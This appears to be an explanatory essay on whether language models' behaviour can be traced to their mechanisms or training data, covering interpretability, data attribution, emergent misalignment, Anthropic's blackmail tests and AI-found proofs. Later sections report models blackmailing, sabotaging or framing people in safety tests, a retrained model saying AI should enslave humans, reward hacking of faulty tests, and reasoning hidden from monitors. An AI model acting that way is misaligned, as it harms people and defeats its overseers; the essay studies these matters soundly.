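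Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reported a good map inside the same network. The researchers could read the taxi's position from the activations for nearly all of Manhattan's 4,516 intersections. In 99.4% of cases, the vector for an intersection also indicated exactly which turns are legal there. To test for streets, they inserted the vector for one intersection, gave the network a turn and checked which intersection's vector grew the most. For 77% of streets, it was the vector for the correct next intersection.

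The network also uses the map. When the researchers changed its recorded position to an intersection beside the destination, the taxi's next turn usually led to the destination. Their criterion was lenient, since one success per intersection was enough. A separate signal gives the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

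The network makes mistakes because it packs the vectors for thousands of intersections into a small part of its available space, so they overlap. On long, unusual trips, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can take over. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal elsewhere. In one common type of failure, removing this interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 90%.

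Vafa and others had considered a similar explanation. They compared the network's map with maps made from real routes with added errors, and rejected the idea that the network had the right map but made a few transcription errors. Losing track of your position is different, because the mistakes depend on where you are and how you got there. It is hard to tell from routes alone whether a driver has a bad map or is lost. Beckmann and colleagues have the better evidence about what is inside this network. Vafa and others' practical warning still holds, because a passenger ends up in the wrong place either way.

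Vafa and others raised a similar problem with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network that predicted orbits very accurately, then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information about forces. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, its guesses should have leaned towards Newtonian forces, but they did not. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that they did not even after training on 20 billion tokens, and compares the network to Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits before Newton explained them. The shape of Mars's orbit is enough to predict where the planet will be next month, but you would need Newton's law to predict what would happen if a second star arrived.

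These networks seem to learn the distinctions that matter for the next token but not others. In Vafa and others' tests on Othello, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found that the taxi network has similar vectors for intersections with the same legal turns. This helps the network because, if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal.

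### How much do these findings cover?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had planned no rhyme or their method had missed the plan.

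Some of the gaps come from the method. The substitute model does not reproduce the original perfectly, so every trace contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. When Claude gives the opposite of "petit" in French, one crucial step seems to work by changing which tokens attention draws on, and the trace does not show that step.

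By 2025 many researchers had become discouraged about features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, reports that different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. For practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally worked no better than simpler methods. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific safety problems.

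In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that the field had been too pessimistic about interpreting single units. Researchers had often cited a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata says the unit responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline that cats and cars share. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, a unit's strong positive and strong negative activity count as separate cases. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that about 90% of these cases have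 one main job and 2–4% are unexplained.

These figures are encouraging, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable, so interpretability has not improved by that much. Neel Nanda thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also worries about completeness, because a unit that detects pointed objects could have a quite different role in combination with another unit. Labelling individual units doesn't explain how they work together, so we could label every unit in Claude correctly and still not know that it adds numbers by two paths.

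AI tools can label hundreds of thousands of units, too many for people to label by hand. But a model can write a plausible label that is wrong, just as Claude gave a plausible but wrong account of how it adds numbers. Researchers still have to test the labels by intervening on the units, or by using the labels to predict what the units will do on new text.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had also shifted its focus. For years its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people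 who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate cases where models misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems.

These are reasons for urgency, but they don't show that a full explanation is impossible. They also don't rule out the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hoped for, since a scan can find a tumour without explaining the whole body. Still, two leading teams have dropped full reverse engineering as their main goal, and nobody has completed it for a large language model.

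### What each view can claim

Ruthenis was right that there is a level between the arithmetic and the behaviour, and that training creates it without showing how it works. But the comparison with an encrypted computation no longer fits well, because researchers have since read positions, plans and intermediate answers from activations, and changed the output by editing them. The claim that "we have no idea" is wrong about how Claude adds 36 and 59, though it is nearly right about most of what Claude does.

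Guest and colleagues can fairly say that nothing found so far is exotic. The findings are rotations, rules of thumb, small tables and maps, all of which run on ordinary multiplications. But their list of what we know about a network would have been the same if Claude had added by carrying the 1, and researchers had to examine the trained model to learn that it does not. The database comparison fits some of the findings, such as the addition table, but not a taxi's position on a route nobody has driven before.

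The view that general patterns in the data explain behaviour gets the most direct support, because researchers found such patterns and showed that the models use them. But "general patterns" is a broad term. It covers both a rule that works for every sum on a clock and a unit that favours answers between 150 and 180, and the two fail in very different ways.

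## Whether behaviour can be traced to the data or predicted from it

If a model's behaviour comes from general patterns in its training text, people should be able to trace an answer back to the text behind it and predict from the text what the model will do. Tracing an answer by removing documents and retraining takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers rely on methods that need less.

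### Counting related phrases

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models' answers with counts from their training text. They used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, the 207 billion tokens on which those models had trained. An n-gram table would not do, because in a document the answer to a question may be several paragraphs away from the words that raise it. The researchers therefore collected pairs of related phrases, one from a test question and one from its correct answer, and estimated

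P(answer phrase | question phrase) = (times both occur in one document) / (times the question phrase occurs)

If "tallest mountain" occurs 1,000 times, and "Mount Everest" is in the same document 400 of those times, the estimate is 0.4. The researchers ranked the pairs by this estimate and by the probability the model gave to the answer phrase, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

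The agreement depended on the task. On trivia questions, it was above 0.35 for the best choice of phrase length and rose with model size. On exam questions that mainly test knowledge, it was above 0.25 but fell as models grew. There was no significant agreement on translation or school mathematics problems. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

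Wang and colleagues call this agreement memorisation and its absence generalisation. But a model that has learned how often Everest appears alongside tall mountains has learned something that many documents share, which also counts as generalisation under the definitions of Morris and colleagues. The study is better read as showing that trivia answers follow simple statistics that anyone with the training text can count, while translations do not. The result for mathematics is weaker because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which leaves few correct answers to explain.

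On all four tasks, even where the rankings disagreed, models that were large enough did better on examples with more related phrase pairs in the Pile.

The researchers also reasoned that if trivia answers depend on familiar phrases, then instructions in familiar wording should help with trivia. To test this prediction, they had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions using phrases that were either common or rare in the training text. The largest Pythia model answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 23.2% with rare ones. For an assistant version of OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the figures were 29% and 10%. On mathematics, the rare wording was slightly better, but no model got more than 8% right.

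### Ranking documents by their influence

Counts can only show that answers correlate with text in the data. Data attribution methods try to estimate which documents contributed to an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used such a method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to study two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For every question, they scored each of 5 million pretraining documents by its estimated contribution to the answer.

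The score estimates what would happen to the answer if training had given one document slightly more weight:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the rate at which the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and H is the curvature of the loss on the whole training text. Extra weight on the document would shift the parameters by −H⁻¹ ∇L. Multiplying this shift by ∇f, the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes with each parameter, gives the effect on the answer. For example, suppose there is a single parameter, the curvature is 4, the document's loss has a slope of 2 and the answer's log-probability has a slope of −3. The parameter shifts by −2/4, or −0.5, and the answer's log-probability rises by −3 × −0.5, or 1.5. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to write down, so the researchers had to approximate it.

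They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-scoring documents, the top 0.01%. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions there, but to only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. They found steps of the answer in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the mathematical answers were not simply missing from the sample.

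For 16 of the 20 slope questions put to the smaller model, and all 20 put to the larger, the top 100 documents included a method for calculating a slope, as a formula or as code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions drew on different documents. To check whether this overlap arose merely because the slope questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment on similar-looking questions that needed no calculation, and mostly found no such overlap.

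This is good evidence that the two models used something general to answer simple mathematical questions, and it agrees with what Nikankin and colleagues found inside other models. The evidence has limits, some of which Ruis and colleagues point out. The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining text. The sample could have missed the documents that matter most for mathematics if they are very rare, though that seems unlikely given how relevant the sampled ones were. The researchers also left out post-training and treated the attention operations as fixed. To validate the scores, they removed highly ranked documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random, but nobody can run that check on the whole pretraining text.

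Even an accurate score measures only the effect of a small change in the weight of one document. If thousands of pages name the tallest mountain, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and the separate scores may be a poor guide to the effect of removing them all.

Attribution also does not show how a model uses a document. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds 36 + 59 and found that it does not carry the 1, although Claude reported that it did. If the most influential pages for this sum were lessons on adding in columns and carrying the 1, they would wrongly suggest that Claude uses that method. The pages could have taught Claude which answers are right without teaching it the method.

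### The same data, different models

Even someone who knew all of a model's training data could not always predict what the model would do. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, and they differed only in random details such as the order of those examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

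The researchers then tested the copies on questions that the training data hardly covered, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on such questions ranged from 0% to 66%. A model can do well on most of the training examples either by answering yes when two sentences share the same words or by attending to who did what to whom. Little in the data favoured one strategy over the other, so chance details of training could determine which one a copy learned.

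*Epicycles All The Way Down* (Krishnan, 2025) connects this problem with a theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Roughly, if the set of possible rules is rich enough, no learner that sees only correct examples can be sure of finding the rule that produced them. For example, a list of grammatical English sentences fits both the grammar of English and a rule that permits only those sentences.

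The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, but in practice networks often learn similar rules. Betker's impression that models trained on the same dataset end up the same is compatible with the BERT experiment, because the 100 copies were nearly indistinguishable on ordinary examples.

### Four predictions, three years later

Scaling laws forecast only a model's loss, but 1a3orn's four predictions of December 2023 were mostly about what models would be able to do.

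The first prediction was that every language model that is good at chess has a lot of chess in its training data. No known model is a counterexample. OpenAI researchers mentioned that same month that GPT-4's pretraining text included games between players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. But the prediction was hard to get wrong, because any large collection of web pages contains a lot of chess. A counterexample would probably require someone to remove the chess on purpose and find that the model still plays well.

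The second prediction was that the first good agents would have been trained on a lot of agent-like data, and would be best where they had the most high-quality data. The first half looks right, though models now produce much of this data themselves, because developers have them attempt large numbers of tasks with tools and reward the successful attempts. The second half is harder to judge. Agents are very good at programming, but programming has plentiful data and its results are also easy for a machine to check, so we cannot tell from this which matters more.

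Nobody has properly tested the third claim, that developers could choose training data for its usefulness to an agent and so build a very effective agent that does badly on MMLU. The leading agents of 2026 can also answer many textbook questions, but this does not refute 1a3orn, who said only that such a model was possible. Companies that sell one model for every purpose have little reason to leave textbooks out of the training data.

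The fourth prediction was that developers would still give models new behaviour through training even when interpretability was 20 times better. Nobody can say whether interpretability has improved that much, but so far developers have behaved as predicted. Anthropic has one of the largest interpretability teams, and when it wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people, it wrote new training data.

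The predictions have held up reasonably well, but mostly because they were cautious. They covered which ingredients an ability needs and which tool developers would use. 1a3orn's remark that people can alter a model during training in "really pretty predictable" ways is more ambitious, and two later cases test it.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one, as intended, did so more than 80% of the time. But the retrained model also gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and others called this effect emergent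 misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the effect depended on the assistant in the training examples inserting flaws without a good reason, not on the flaws alone.

Other researchers soon produced the same effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that even a minimal adapter can produce it. Harmless data can have similarly odd effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a later experiment by Betley and others in which a model trained on outdated bird names began to answer unrelated questions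 as if it were living in the 19th century.

Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post summarising the research, reports that AI safety experts failed to predict the result when researchers surveyed them beforehand.

One explanation is that models learn from their pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on covertly harmful code makes a malicious character more likely. Researchers have found features in the activations that correspond to such characters, and intervening on them changes how misaligned the answers are. Work by Soligo and others suggests why training on a narrow topic makes models harmful in general. Becoming harmful in general lowers the loss on the training examples further than becoming harmful only in code or medicine, and it holds up better when researchers disturb the parameters. A model that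 behaves badly on only one topic has to represent that topic as an exception, which the broad change apparently avoids.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the new training as wearing away the model's earlier alignment training, so that nothing really new emerges. The two accounts overlap, since a malicious character may remain once the training that held it back is gone. When *Nature* published the experiment in January 2026, Nature Asia still said it was unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

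### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The second case began with the safety test in which Claude 4 tried to blackmail an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove such behaviour. The tests placed the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

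The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant behaves well, but the rate fell only to 15%. In many of these examples the assistant just ignored the opportunity to misbehave. When the assistant instead explained its ethical reasons in the training examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

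They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of very different data, conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant in these conversations has no tools, no goal of its own and nobody to blackmail. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on cases like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier commercial model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on imitations of the test and its blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

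The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the revision, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

These results support 1a3orn's view that developers control a model through its data, but they give less support to the idea that the effects are predictable. Kutasov and colleagues describe several of the effects as surprising, and say that trying many variants of a dataset was among the most important parts of the work. They do not fully understand why documents about the constitution teach a model its contents better than conversations with the same contents.

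The results are even stranger when compared with emergent misalignment. In both cases, researchers trained on a narrow set of actions. Training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour on subjects far from code, but training on refusals to blackmail changed little outside similar situations.

### Explanations that arrive late

The two are easy to reconcile if a model generalises from an action to the sort of character who would do it. Someone who quietly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways. But a person who passes up a chance to commit blackmail may be virtuous, or may not have noticed the chance, so silent refusals would reveal less about character than advice that gives reasons. Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the reasons matter.

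This may well be right, but if training on insecure code had affected only the model's code, people would have explained that just as easily, by saying that the model learned about code because its training data was code. "The model learned a general pattern from its data" fits either result because it doesn't specify how general the pattern is, so the result that occurred isn't evidence for it.

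An explanation made after the fact can gain support later if it leads to a prediction that might fail. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail has done this to some extent. The researchers suspected that their safety training, which consisted mostly of chats, had not covered situations where Claude acts on its own, so Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it was pretrained on. If so, an AI with another name should behave worse, because safety training had shaped the character called Claude, and this is what the researchers found. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs should also help, even if nobody in the stories faces blackmail. When the researchers trained a model on such stories together with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Neither result was certain in advance, and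 someone who thought a faulty reward had taught Claude to blackmail people would not have expected either.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) came closer to predicting emergent misalignment from the model's state. The retrained models give much less aligned answers to some questions than to others. The researchers were able to use the activations each test question produced before the narrow training to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better in general. This suggests that the data and the starting model largely determined the behaviour, unlike in the BERT experiment, although the researchers varied the schedule on only one dataset.

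Predictions of this sort use the model's internals as well as its data. This partly supports the reader who told 1a3orn that examining a model's internals is a way to study generalisation.

### Mathematics that nobody had written

The oldest form of the view that data explains behaviour is that models recombine what people have written. In 2026, models began to solve problems whose solutions were not in any text, which was a hard test of this view.

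On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

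On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day.

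Few people had expected Claude and Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In May 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* said that language models could not produce new ideas and were finding rare cases where experts had overlooked a fairly simple approach. In August, the same magazine's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributed another result, whose main step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces". That month a research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann conjectured, up from 41.6%, but Anthropic said it did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected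 a proof around 2035 a week before it appeared.

These results refute the view that models only recombine stretches of text, though not necessarily every version of the recombination view. A model can recite novels, but nobody had written this proof before, and stitching together plausible sentences from mathematics papers would not produce 17 million lines that pass a checker.

If the claim is that models recombine ideas, it can still be true, but it explains much less than its supporters hoped. Every step of a Lean proof applies fixed rules to definitions and earlier results, so in a sense all proofs, including those by people, are recombinations. The hard part is choosing what to combine and in what order. Suppose a proof needs a particular sequence of ten techniques, out of 1,000 that mathematicians know. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and trying a billion of them every second would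 take about 30 trillion years. Something in the model must make good sequences much more likely than bad ones, and calling the proof a recombination doesn't identify it.

Mathematicians do not yet agree on how new the ideas in the proofs are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, though nobody had had the courage or foresight to combine them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. At first glance he thought the full proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Stepanov, who worked on an analogous problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting before it got ahead of him with dozens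 of surprising steps.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Making such a connection is a kind of recombination. If that is what Claude did, then combining existing ideas is enough to solve what was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and calling a model a mere recombiner no longer implies any particular limit on it.

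Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". They have the complete text and have checked every line, but they don't have an explanation short enough to understand. Ruthenis and Amodei make a similar complaint about language models.

### When the model produces the data

Describing such models as recombining human text also leaves out training on rewards, which is now a large part of how they learn. In this training, the model attempts a problem many times, a person or program judges the attempts, and the steps in successful attempts become more likely. The method suits mathematics well because a program like Lean can judge a proof without a person. Yudkowsky, in the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test".

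Rewarding a model for correct answers can produce behaviour that pretraining did not, even though the rewards carry very little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so ten million verdicts carry at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, while the model's own attempts may run to billions of tokens. The effects of these small selections accumulate. Once training has made a lucky step routine, the model can try things that depend on it, and some of those succeed and become routine in turn. Similarly, a cabbage breeder only chooses which plants to keep, but after enough generations this produces plants that never grew in the wild.

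Rewards also help with the problem that Krishnan raises. Ordinary text seldom shows a model what people would have rejected, whereas a failed attempt is an example of what not to do and eliminates rules that the human text left open. But the judge may have gaps too, and a model can learn to satisfy a faulty test without solving the problem. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* lists examples of such cheating among the kinds of training data that have produced emergent misalignment.

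This makes it harder to explain a model by its data. Developers can search the pretraining text before training starts, but the attempts do not exist until the model makes them, and they depend on its parameters at that moment. The developers choose only the problems and a way of judging answers in advance. To trace a step in a proof back to something a person wrote, a researcher might have to go through thousands of earlier attempts, each of which depended on others. Ruis and colleagues did not face this problem because they considered only pretraining.

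1a3orn's prediction about chess shows how broad the meaning of "data" has become. Leela learned from games it played against itself. If a language model became good at chess in the same way, its training data would include a great deal of chess, so the prediction would hold even if the text it was first trained on contained no human games.
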